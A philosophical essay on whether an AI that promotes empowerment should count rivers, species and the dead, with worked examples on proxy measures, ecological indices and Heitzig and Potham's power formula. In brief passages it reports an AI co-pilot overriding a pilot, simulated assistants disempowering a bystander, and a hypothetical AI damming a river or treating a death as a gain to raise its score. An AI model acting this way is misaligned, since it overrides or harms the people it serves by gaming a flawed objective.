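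*AI as a Child of Mother Earth* (Xu and Ge, 2024) includes a short story about Fir, a household robot that brews tea to suit its owner's mood and the weather. Fir says it guesses the owner's mood correctly about 60% of the time and understands "Earth's mood" even better. The story is meant to help designers imagine AI that cares about nature, so it would be unfair to treat it as a technical proposal. But the owner can tell Fir when it has guessed wrong, so Fir could estimate its accuracy. Fir gives no such figure for the Earth's mood, and the Earth can't correct its guesses.

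### AI systems that speak for the dead

We should distinguish carrying out a dead person's recorded instructions from generating new wishes for them. Suppose a woman's will leaves her house to her niece if the niece has a child by 2040, and otherwise to a hospital. A program that checks the birth records and transfers the house is an executor. If it makes fewer mistakes than a human executor, it gives more power to living people who sign such wills, as any more reliable executor would.

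An AI simulation of a dead person can answer questions the person never considered. In May 2025, an Arizona court sentenced the man who had shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote a statement for him, and her husband and a friend used AI to make a video of his likeness delivering it. The likeness said it was an AI recreation, then spoke to the killer about forgiveness. The judge praised the video and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

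Wales wrote every word of the script, but it differed from her own views. She had not forgiven the killer, and in her own statement she asked for the maximum sentence. She said that she had tried to write what her brother would have said. If so, the script depended on something about him that she had not chosen, and she would have written a different one for a vengeful man. But it depended on him only through her judgement of what he was like. He left no statement about his own killing to compare with the script, so a friend who thought that she had misjudged him could only have offered a different opinion.

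The AI did not give Wales's brother any more influence. She could have told the judge that she thought her brother would have forgiven the man, and the judge would have learned the same thing about him. The video presented her belief in his face and voice, as if it were his own speech, which may have made it more moving. He had not authorised it. In Hobbes's terms, she represented him by fiction, whereas an executor truly represents the testator who named them.

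A system that writes its own script from a dead person's letters and recordings would rely less on one relative's judgement. It would also be easier to test if the person took part while alive. She could answer 200 yes-or-no questions, let the system learn from half of them and see how well it predicted the rest. But accuracy alone could mislead her. If people of her age and background answer yes 80% of the time, a system that always answers yes will be right about 80% of the time for a typical member of that group, without using any information about her. It would be more useful to compare the system's accuracy with how well a simulation of somebody else from the same background predicts her answers.

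Even a good score is evidence only about the kinds of question she answered. Suppose her family asks the simulation in 2070 whether to let a company use her voice in a kind of entertainment that did not exist when she died. Two versions that did equally well on the 200 questions might disagree. Her records may not show which is right, and she can't settle it, so the decision would fall to whoever picks the version or words the question.

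She could accept this in advance by directing her family, in her will, to follow whatever the simulation recommends, just as she might give a trustee discretion over her money. The simulation would then truly represent her, because she had authorised it, and handing over the decision would be an exercise of her own power. But a trustee's investments in 2070 are the trustee's decisions, even if she chose him well. The simulation's answer about her voice would likewise be a new decision, and the people who maintain the system would hold most of the power to shape it.

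## Whether stand-in measures are arbitrary

Someone simulating a dead woman can work from her letters, but a designer who wants to measure a river's power has no such record. According to step 6 of the incoherence objection, the designer's choice of proxy is arbitrary. This could mean that the designer has no good reason for the choice, or only that facts about the river don't determine it. The second can be true without the first. A town can have good reasons to set a street's speed limit at 30 miles an hour rather than 90, even though nothing about the street fixes it at exactly 30.

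### Five choices

Suppose an AI has to judge whether removing an old weir (a low dam) would empower a river, and its designers decide to use the river's fish as a proxy. They still have at least five choices to make, and in this invented case each of them can change the verdict:

- *Boundary.* Four species from the lower river spread into the headwaters, so the headwaters gain four. But two species lived only in the still pool behind the weir, so the river as a whole loses two.
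- *Outcome variable.* The river has fewer species than before, but the total weight of its fish goes up.
- *Level of detail.* Both of the lost species have close relatives elsewhere in the river, so a count of families shows no change.
- *Horizon.* The gain in weight takes ten years. In the first year, mud from behind the weir kills many of the fish.
- *Baseline.* The river has 18 species after the removal and had 20 before it. But the weir was about to collapse, and a sudden collapse would have left only 15.

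All of these measures are respectable, and designers could find one to support keeping the weir or removing it, whichever they wanted. The three readings of the toy river raised a similar problem, but they at least differed on what the river does. The fish measures don't include an action variable.

### Order and reserve

Measures with more theory behind them can disagree just as sharply. Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying sustainability*, treat an ecosystem as a network of flows, such as the carbon that passes from prey to predators. They use two quantities from information theory:

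Ascendency = Σ f log₂(f × T / (out × in))

Overhead = Σ f log₂(out × in / f²)

Each sum runs over all the flows. f is the size of one flow, T is the total of all flows, "out" is the total flow leaving the source of f, and "in" is the total flow entering its destination. Ascendency measures how orderly the network is, or how much we learn about a unit's destination from knowing its source. Overhead, which the 2009 paper calls "reserve", measures the remaining uncertainty, and so how many alternative routes there are.

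In network X, A sends 2 units to C, and B sends 2 units to D. Anyone who knows a unit's source knows its destination. The source therefore gives 1 bit of information about the destination of each of the 4 units, so the ascendency is 4 × 1 = 4 and the overhead is 0. In network Y, A and B each send 1 unit to C and 1 unit to D. A unit's source now gives no information about its destination, so the ascendency is 0. For each unit, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the destination given the source, and 1 bit about the source given the destination, so the overhead is 4 × 2 = 8.

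Either ascendency or overhead could stand for a system's power. Ulanowicz and colleagues describe ascendency as "directed power" and overhead as a reserve of flexible actions for meeting new disturbances. Whether X or Y has more power therefore depends on whether power means getting things done or having options.

The cypress wetlands of southern Florida illustrate the trade-off between ascendency and overhead. Carbon there passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. If the fish, the most efficient route, displaced the others, ascendency would rise from 53.9 to 100.3 and overhead would fall from 121.3 to zero. A virus that wiped out the fish would then cut off the alligators' supply. If the turtles and snakes were still in place, the total flow might drop only from 102.6 to 99.7. The choice between the two quantities therefore depends partly on how far ahead one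 looks, because the single route delivers more carbon until a virus strikes.

A defender of these measures could fairly reply that ascendency and overhead are complementary. Ulanowicz and colleagues think an ecosystem needs both, and they combine them into a single measure, robustness. Robustness depends on α, which is ascendency divided by the sum of ascendency and overhead. It is zero when α is 0 or 1, and for a given total flow it is highest at some value in between.

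| Measure | Network X | Network Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Ascendency | 4 | 0 | X |
| Overhead | 0 | 8 | Y |
| Ascendency plus overhead | 4 | 8 | Y |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Robustness gives sensible results for X and Y, since one has no reserve and the other no order. But someone has to choose the best value of α. Ulanowicz and colleagues chose 0.46, the centre of the range in which they found real ecosystems. They admit that one edge of this range was partly arbitrary and that the best value "is bound to remain controversial". Others, including Wei and Zhou (2026) in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, put it at 1/e, or about 0.37.

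The difference matters for Cone Spring, a small ecosystem that ecologists often use as an example, because its α of 0.418 lies between the two values. If the best value is 0.46, the spring can take more order, and extra flow along its main route (from plants to dead matter to bacteria) would improve its balance. If it is 0.37, the spring is already too orderly and the same extra flow would make the balance worse. Fertiliser washing into the spring would add flow in roughly this way, so the choice of value determines whether a little pollution counts as good or bad for the spring. Ulanowicz and colleagues acknowledge that if their value is too high, warnings based on it will come too late.

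The level of detail affects these measures too. If an ecologist who can't tell C from D records them as one group, networks X and Y become identical, with an ascendency of 0 and an overhead of 4. Wei and Zhou prove that a network of only two groups, each sending something to the other, always has an α of 1 and therefore no resilience. An ecologist who divided a pond into "plants" and "everything else" would get this result whatever the pond was like. Ulanowicz and colleagues note that, in practice, almost all the ecosystems above their best value come from early studies with only a few groups, and that more detailed studies tend to give lower values.

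### Indices of ecosystem health

Conservation agencies more often use indices of ecosystem health. Costanza and Mageau (1999) define a healthy ecosystem as one that can maintain its structure and function over time under external stress. They divide health into vigour, organisation and resilience, and combine the three into one assessment.

Any such combination needs weights. Suppose we take total flow as vigour, ascendency as organisation and overhead as resilience, and rescale each so that the better network scores 1. X and Y then tie if organisation and resilience have equal weight. Otherwise, the network that does better on the more heavily weighted of the two wins. *Assessing Regional Ecosystem Conditions Using Geospatial Techniques*, a review of such methods, reports that results are sensitive to the weights and that about half of assessments weight everything equally. The usual justification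 is that there is no evidence for unequal weights, but there may be none for equal weights either.

Published indices give quite different results when applied to the same samples. For *Comparison of different macroinvertebrates bioassessment indices in a large near‐natural watershed* (2024), Liu, Qi and colleagues collected insects and other small animals at 147 sites on streams around a Chinese reservoir. An index of diversity rated 44% of the sites good or excellent. Another index gives points to each family of animals, with more for those that cannot tolerate pollution, and adds them up. It rated 28% of the sites good or excellent, but using the *average* of the same points raised that to 96%. A stream with five sensitive families worth 8 points each would have a total of 40, which the study grades as "fair", and an average of 8, which it grades as "excellent".

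Some of this gap comes only from where the researchers drew the lines between grades, which doesn't affect how each index ranks the sites. But the indices also ranked the sites differently. When one index that largely duplicated another is left out, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.25 to 0.63 in strength. The streams were mostly clean and ran through forest, so there were few large differences to detect, and the indices might agree better where pollution varies more.

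Choi, Liang and Ma (2025), in *Assessment of Ecological Quality Status in Shellfish Farms in South Korea*, compared five indices based on animals living in the seabed. They sampled ten places in a bay in November 2022 and again in December. One index, BOPA, rated 75% of the samples acceptable, while another, AMBI, rated only 45% acceptable. AMBI and a third index, BENTIX, agreed no better than chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that BENTIX does not suit the bay because it was designed for the nutrient-poor eastern Mediterranean. But *Evaluating the effectiveness of biotic indices for long-term ecological quality assessment*, a study of the heavily polluted Odiel Estuary in Spain, found that BENTIX agreed closely with two other indices, while AMBI was among those that agreed less. So poor agreement in one place isn't enough reason to discard an index everywhere.

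All five indices did agree that conditions in the Korean bay were better in December than in November, when the samples were taken soon after boats had dragged nets along the seabed to harvest shellfish. This is encouraging, because an AI mainly needs a measure of whether its actions make things better or worse. However, some of the agreement came from a shared rule that any sample with fewer than four species counts as "bad". Three of the ten November samples fell under that rule, so every index gave them the same grade.

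A deeper criticism is that "health" is only a metaphor when applied to ecosystems. Newman argues in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments* that calling an ecosystem healthy describes how it functions and does not imply that anything is going well or badly *for* the ecosystem. He also thinks people disagree about concepts like ecosystem health because they have different values, so better measurements may not settle the matter. Rapport (1995) defends the term in *Ecosystem Health*, saying that one can diagnose an ecosystem's troubles from signs of distress or a loss of resilience without believing that the ecosystem is an organism.

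Rapport seems right about diagnosis, since a mechanic can find out what is wrong with a car without supposing that it suffers. But the mechanic knows what the car is for, and a doctor can ask patients whether they feel better, so both have something to check their instruments against. When two indices disagree about a bay, ecologists can check which one better predicts oxygen levels or the return of a species, but somebody still has to decide which of those predictions matters most.

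### Lake Erie and Los Cedros

Courts have had to decide whether rights for ecosystems are definite enough to enforce. In 2014, toxic algae in Lake Erie left Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. In February 2019, the city's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm sued the next day. A year later, in *Drewes Farms Partnership v. City of Toledo*, federal judge Jack Zouhary struck the measure down as too vague. He found no guidance in the text on how a prosecutor, judge or jury would decide which conduct infringed those rights. He thought its drafters had avoided the hard choices between protecting the environment and allowing economic activity.

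In November 2021, Ecuador's Constitutional Court barred mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest where the government had allowed companies to look for metals. Ecuador's constitution gives nature the right to exist and to maintain its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. This wording is not much more precise than the Toledo text, but the constitution also requires the state to restrict activities that could cause extinctions, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles. Los Cedros is home to many threatened species, including the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. The court held that uncertainty about such serious and irreversible harm was a reason for caution.

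So judges can sometimes decide cases using broad language about an ecosystem. The courts also faced different tasks. Toledo's measure threatened people with fines, so a farmer spreading fertiliser needed to know in advance how much was too much. The Ecuadorian court had to decide whether to allow mining in one exceptional forest. Its judgment is little help in choosing between two management plans that would both protect the monkeys, which is the kind of choice an AI managing forests would face constantly.

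Zouhary thought Toledo could probably pass a valid law against water pollution if it drafted one carefully, and he pointed to Madison, Wisconsin's limits on fertilisers containing phosphorus. Such a rule is a proxy that states precisely what people may spread on their lawns. A precise rule can still be arbitrary, as a ban on swimming on Tuesdays would be, but limits on phosphorus are not, because phosphorus feeds algae and people want to drink the water. These are good reasons for the rule, but not evidence that phosphorus measures the lake's power.

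### Measuring people's power

If these choices made a measure worthless, measures of human power would seem to be worthless too. Suppose a woman can live in either of two towns. The first has four jobs, and she has a 50% chance of getting whichever one she tries for. The second has two jobs, with an 80% chance for each. If we treat each job as a possible goal and ignore any delay, her goal-attainment power depends on ζ, the exponent that rewards reliability. When ζ is 2, her power is 0 bits in the first town and 0.36 bits in the second. When ζ is 1.2, it is 0.80 bits in the first and 0.61 in the second, so the ranking reverses. The axioms of Heitzig and Potham allow any value above 1, though they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

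The set of possible goals is also a choice. If it included living near the sea, an inland town might score lower. Heitzig and Potham also note that a rival approach would require a list of fundamental human capabilities, which is difficult to compile. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that measuring empowerment in the formal sense requires users to make several choices that can affect the result.

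Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a person's agency depends on the observer's frame as much as a river's does, which supports the same reply. But a frame-dependent measurement is not necessarily arbitrary. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and anyone who knows which frame is in use can work out the right answer. Some facts are also the same in every frame, such as whether the passenger bumped into the ticket inspector. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One possibility they mention, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to prefer the frames that best predict or explain behaviour.

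On that principle, we have much more reason to attribute goals to people than to rivers. If we suppose that a woman wants a job and knows the train times, we can predict that she will be on the platform at eight, which would be very hard to work out from the physics of her body. Adding a goal to a model of rain and slopes doesn't improve its flood predictions. This difference in how people and rivers behave, rather than a designer's taste, is a good reason to use frames in which people have goals and rivers don't.

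A woman can also dispute a measure of her own power. Salge and colleagues suggest that if people judge situations by something like empowerment, the situations they prefer should tend to have high empowerment. For instance, most people would rather be free than in prison. If a formula gave a prisoner a higher score than a free woman, the prisoner could point out the mistake, and designers would have good reason to listen. The woman choosing between towns could say that she would rather have two good chances than four poor ones, or that both scores are meaningless because neither town has childcare. She might be wrong about her chances or too frightened to complain, but her testimony is still evidence about which goals belong in the set and how much reliability matters to her.

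The dead can't answer questions about what they wanted, but the wording of a will rules out most of the possible standards of success. If a will leaves "my books" to a niece, the executor may wonder whether that includes the notebooks, and a court may have to decide. But the will already establishes that success means giving her the books, not selling them to repair the roof.

A river can't object to a measure or leave a text, such as a will, to check it against. If fish die in water that a sensor reported as full of oxygen, their deaths can show that the reading was wrong, but not that oxygen was the wrong thing to measure. A guardian can object for the river, but only based on the guardian's own view of what it needs. Infants can't object to a measure either, though most will later be able to say whether their parents gave them enough freedom. Measures of human power also involve choices,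 but people and their wills can provide evidence about those choices that a river can't.

### Acting only where proxies agree

Since there is no special reason to choose any single proxy for the river, an AI could consult several and act only if all the reasonable ones favoured the same action. It would never pour cyanide into a river, because that reduces the number of species, the weight of fish and almost any index of health. It would do nothing about the weir, because the proxies disagree. The decision would then not depend on which proxy the designers preferred.

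The rule becomes less useful as the list gets longer. Five unrelated proxies, each equally likely to rise or fall, would all move the same way only once in 16 times, and ten would do so only once in 512. Real proxies agree more often because many of them respond to the same things, but that also makes their agreement weaker evidence. For example, doubling every flow in an ecosystem never lowers any of the five measures in the table, because they all grow in proportion to the flows. All five would therefore indicate an improvement in a pond where every flow had doubled, even if the extra flow came from sewage and nobody would call the pond improved.

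The European Union's Water Framework Directive contains a cautious rule of this kind. A river can have good ecological status only if every group of organisms assessed reaches that standard, so healthy plants can't make up for missing fish. This prevents governments from hiding a serious problem in an average, but it also makes healthy rivers more likely to fail. With five independent tests that each wrongly failed a healthy river one time in ten, only 59% of healthy rivers would pass. Under the directive, such an error usually leads to an unnecessary clean-up, but if an AI did nothing whenever its proxies disagreed, an error could also let a river dry out.

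Waiting for agreement therefore favours whichever baseline is chosen. If the AI compares its plans with doing nothing, every disagreement favours whatever would have happened anyway. Somebody also has to decide which proxies are reasonable. If the list included the number of boats on the river, that proxy could block any plan to remove a harbour. The rule is most useful for ruling out actions that nearly everyone would regard as damage, which it can do even with an imperfect list.

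### Setting the proxy by an accountable procedure

The other option is to have a public body choose the proxy instead of the designers. It could publish its reasons, let the people affected challenge them, and review the choice after some years. It should make the choice before anyone knows which projects the proxy will favour. The supporters of a particular weir would then find it harder to pick the boundary or baseline that suits them.

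Toledo's experience shows that a vote alone is not enough, because the Bill of Rights that voters approved left the difficult choices to whoever would later enforce it. A useful procedure has to produce something that a farmer or an AI can apply, such as a limit on phosphorus, and it has to include the right people. The measure covered the whole Lake Erie watershed, although most people who live there could not vote in Toledo. Zouhary held that this reach exceeded the city's authority.

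When a proxy is chosen through a good procedure, it reflects a public decision, made for reasons people can examine, and not merely the designer's preferences. But the procedure doesn't make the proxy a measure of the river's power, since voting can't reveal how much power a river has. If a committee voted to double the weight it gives to dragonflies, the river's score might rise without any change in the river.

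The name designers give the number also affects how well people can hold them to account. If an AI reports that it has raised the oxygen in a river by a tenth, a fisherman can test the water, and a farmer can ask whether the gain was worth what was given up for it. Neither would know what to check if the AI reported instead that it had made the river 10% more powerful.

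## What including them would do to an AI's objective

An AI that promotes empowerment needs a list of those whose power counts. Its designers could leave rivers, species and the dead off the list, include them with whatever power a formula assigns them, or include them and use a proxy for their power, such as the oxygen in a river's water. The choice also affects people, because each addition to the list can change how much everyone else's power counts.

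### Counting only living people

An AI whose objective included only living people would still have reasons to keep a river, since people drink from it, fish in it and water their crops with it. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds a less obvious reason, because it counts possible goals as well as actual ones. Suppose people can drain a lake but nobody can refill it. While the lake is full, people can either keep it full or drain it, which is worth 1 bit if we ignore delay. Once someone drains it, a dry bed is the only possible outcome, which is worth 0 bits.

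Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that their AI would avoid irreversible changes in the environment and manage resources sustainably, but they do not prove it. Their formal result covers a narrower case, in which a person orders one of two final actions and the AI can ask her to confirm before it obeys. If she makes a mistake one time in ten and is fairly patient, the AI asks for confirmation once and then does as she says. This would protect a lake if she ordered it drained by mistake, but not if she was sure she wanted it drained.

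This value does not depend on the lake's own condition. A pond of mine waste that people could clean up but never recreate is also worth 1 bit while they leave it alone, unless the waste reduces their options in other ways.

The dead fare worse than the lake, because their wishes add nothing to the AI's objective. Suppose a woman who has since died wanted a wood left standing forever, and nobody alive agrees with her. The standing wood still counts as something living people might want, but her wish gives it no extra weight. If they decide to fell it, the AI has no reason to object on her behalf.

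Wills are a partial exception, because reliable executors give living people power over what happens after they die. Heitzig and Potham show that, with a single perfectly rational person, their AI does at least as well if it binds itself in advance, because she can plan better when she knows what it will do. An AI could therefore have good reason to bind itself to carry out her will. If it only promised to, and after her death counted only the people still alive, it would lose its original reason for keeping the promise.

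Leaving something that can act out of the objective creates a different problem, because the AI may disempower it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment on a grid that the user shared with a bystander. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, even though nobody had told it to harm the bystander. These are small artificial worlds, but the results give some reason to include otters and turtles in an AI's objective. Unlike a river, these animals have options, and an AI that ignored them could easily take those options away.

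### Members whose power cannot rise

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's goal-attainment power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. If ξ is 1, a person with 10 bits adds 1/1,024 to the sum and a person with 0 bits adds 1. A smaller sum gives a higher P.

With 100 people at 10 bits each, P is 3.36. Raising everyone to 11 bits halves the sum and adds 1 bit to P. Adding a river whose power is 0 bits whatever anyone does lowers P to −0.13, and raising each person to 11 bits then adds only 0.07 bits. Heitzig and Potham define the sum over humans, so this example tests an extension of their formula and doesn't show a fault in the version they proposed.

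The effect of including them depends heavily on ξ. The 2026 paper allows any value above zero, while Heitzig and Potham (2025) called for at least 1 and chose 1.

| ξ | Gain in P from one more bit each, people only | The same gain with one member fixed at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.0001 |

The more the objective favours the weakest, the more a member who cannot be helped drowns out everyone who can.

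The river adds the same amount to every sum, so if one state of the world had a higher P than another before, it still does, as one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires. The size of the gain still matters, though, because their AI does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses better actions with higher probability, and a parameter β sets how strongly it favours them. In their 2025 experiment, β was 5 at the end of training. Suppose the AI makes a single choice between leaving the 100 people at 10 bits and raising them to 11, and the other parameters are 1. It picks the improvement 97% of the time without the river and 56% of the time with it.

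Designers could restore the 97% by raising β to about 76, but Heitzig and Potham deliberately limit β so that the AI doesn't optimize too hard for a measure that may be wrong.

Choices that involve time or risk can change direction altogether. The long-term objective is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ],

where the sum runs over future times t, E is the average over what might happen, and γ discounts the future. A larger η makes the AI prefer steadier power over time, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. The table compares two plans for the same 100 people, with η = 2, ρ = 1 and a discount too small to matter.

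| Plan | L, people only | L with one member fixed at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits each in both decades | 5.71 | −1.27 |
| 9.5 bits each in the first decade, 12 in the second | 5.67 | −1.23 |

If only the people are counted, the steady plan is better. With the river included, the AI prefers to make the people worse off for a decade in exchange for a larger gain later, although neither plan does anything for the river. The river's constant 1 makes up most of each decade's sum, so the AI gives less weight to how unevenly the people's small share is spread across the decades. The same reversal occurs with η = 1 and ρ = 2 if the two decades are replaced by two equally likely outcomes. If η and ρ are both 1, adding the river doesn't change the ranking of plans of equal length. The 2026 paper allows any positive values for both, but the 2025 version requires η to be greater than 1.

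So far the river's score has been fixed, but if the AI can change it, the AI may raise it in ways that nobody intended. In the version of the measure that allows negative scores, putting the gate back on the toy river raises its score from −2 bits to 0. That would add 1.90 bits to P, while giving each of the 100 people another bit would add 0.02, so the AI would dam the river to empower it. The 2026 version doesn't allow scores below zero, but the gate would still raise the river's score.

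A patient in a permanent coma could cause the same flattening as the river if her score were 0. But dropping people from the sum once they can no longer gain would be dangerous. If one of the 100 people dies and stays in the sum at 0 bits, P falls by about 3.5. If she is dropped, P rises by 0.01, so the AI would count her death as a slight improvement. People who die during a plan therefore need to stay in the sum, since the AI's choices may decide whether they die. That reason does not apply to someone who died in 1850. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings.

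### The weight of numbers

A proxy avoids the problem of the fixed score by giving the AI something it can raise, but it can also give the new members enormous weight. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion humans have been born. About 8 billion of them are alive, which leaves about 109 billion dead. If everyone counted equally, the dead would have 93% of the weight.

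Suppose the proxy gives a dead person 1 bit if the AI acts on their probable wishes and 0 if it does not, and each living person has 10 bits. With ξ = 1, raising 16 billion of the dead from 0 to 1 would outweigh taking all 10 bits from every person alive. Heitzig and Potham weighted the formula toward the weakest to protect people with few options, but here that weighting works against the living because the dead have the lowest scores.

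The estimate of 117 billion is rough. PRB calls it "part science and part art", because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human history. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* says the figure is far too low. A higher figure would give the dead even more weight in the AI's objective.

Ecosystems are harder to count than people, because a forest, a pond in the forest, and a rotting log beside the pond could each count as one. If a river with a proxy score of 3 bits enters the list as one member, it adds 1/8 to the sum. If a new map divides it into eight stretches with 3 bits each, they add 1, as much as a member with no power at all. The AI then has eight times as much reason to attend to the same water. Designers could give all rivers together a fixed share of the weight, but they would have to choose the share and give up the axiom that every member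 counts alike.

Pumo would reject this kind of counting altogether. In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, the second part of an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pumo argues that agency is a continuous property of whole systems and does not simply add up. Suppose someone separated all the cells of a human body, kept each one alive in its own box, and gave it every choice a cell can handle. However many cells there were, they would not have the range of possibilities open to the person, because they could no longer act together.

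This is a good argument against adding up the power of parts, and it would apply to the eight stretches of river. Pumo proposes instead to maximise the possibilities open to the system as a whole, but gives no formula for them and describes the essay as extremely speculative.

### Is a wider circle more robust?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggests, with some justification, that wider conceptions of agency are more robust in the long term. He warns that an AI devoted to a narrow set of individuals might try to end reproduction, and thinks a broader target would make this less likely. He also expects people to change a great deal, perhaps by moving their minds onto computers. An objective that covered only beings with present-day human biology might then leave out their successors.

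Both examples concern beings that will have goals and options of their own. Cannell calls empowerment robust mainly because power helps with almost any goal (instrumental convergence). That gives no reason to add a river to an AI's objective, because a river has no goals.

Which beings are added matters more to the objective than how many. Adding a being with a steady 10 bits to the 100 people reduces the value of their improvement only from 1 bit to 0.99, whereas adding one stuck at 0 reduces it to 0.07. A cautious designer might therefore be fairly free in including animals they are unsure about, but leave out things that seem unable to gain options.

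Cannell leaves open how an AI should combine the power of many agents, and wonders whether it could treat them all as one coordinated agent. That would remove the flattening, since 100 people with independent choices of 10 bits each would have 1,000 bits together and a powerless river would add nothing. But the total would be the same if one person had all 1,000 bits and the other 99 had none.

Pumo gives a different reason for a wide circle, arguing that more agency is good for any agent, sentient or not, because more choice helps it get whatever it wants. Some wants seem to be counterexamples, such as those of tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, both mentioned in a comment on Cannell's essay. The comment also cites an experiment with a simulated lunar lander, in which an AI co-pilot with too much weight on the human's empowerment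 tended to override the pilot and hover instead of landing. Cannell replied that other settings did help the pilot, and that landing would be the empowering choice in a longer game with limited fuel.

Pumo proposes that people who want fewer options should be able to reconsider. Someone who chose to live as a medieval peasant in a simulation, with no memory of having chosen it, would be woken from time to time and asked whether to continue. This safeguard is reasonable for a person, but it does not help with something that wants nothing, because the original argument for choice was that it helps people get what they want.

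Even if Pumo is right about agents without feelings, rivers may not benefit. Pumo classes rocks and chess programs as tools, which add to agency mainly as extensions of something else, and holds that the best one can do for a tool is to use it and perhaps preserve it. A river would probably count as a tool too. Pumo values biodiversity, but as a means of keeping more possibilities open for the whole system.

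### A separate duty to protect

Designers could instead keep rivers, species and the dead off the list and give the AI separate duties towards them. It might have to keep a river's flow above a stated minimum, avoid raising any species' risk of extinction, and carry out valid wills for a limited number of years. Within those limits it would promote the power of people, and perhaps of animals.

A rule about the river removes the flattening because it adds no term to the sum. Raising 100 people from 10 bits to 11 is still worth 1 bit, however many rivers have rules, unless doing so would break one of those rules. Redrawing the map also doesn't turn one river's claim into eight, as long as the rule still requires the same flow in the same places.

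Yang and colleagues note that research on the side effects of AI has typically dealt with passive parts of the environment, such as objects that an AI breaks or puts out of reach. Some of these methods compare the result of the AI's actions with a baseline and penalise the difference. Such a penalty would discourage an AI from lowering a river's flow, but it would not require the AI to stop a farmer from doing so. Designers who want that would need to write a stronger duty.

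Strict rules have their own problems. Heitzig and Potham consider using human power as a limit on an AI with some other aim, and warn that requiring human power never to fall might leave the AI with no permissible action. A rule setting a minimum flow for a river could do the same in a drought, when nothing the AI does will keep the river high enough. And if the rule had no exceptions, the AI would let a town go without drinking water to keep the river a centimetre above its limit.

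Somebody therefore has to decide whether the town or the river comes first. If the river is included in the sum, that decision still gets made, but it depends on ξ, the choice of proxy and the number of rivers on the map, where the people of the town are unlikely to find it. They could read a rule that puts drinking water first and object to it.
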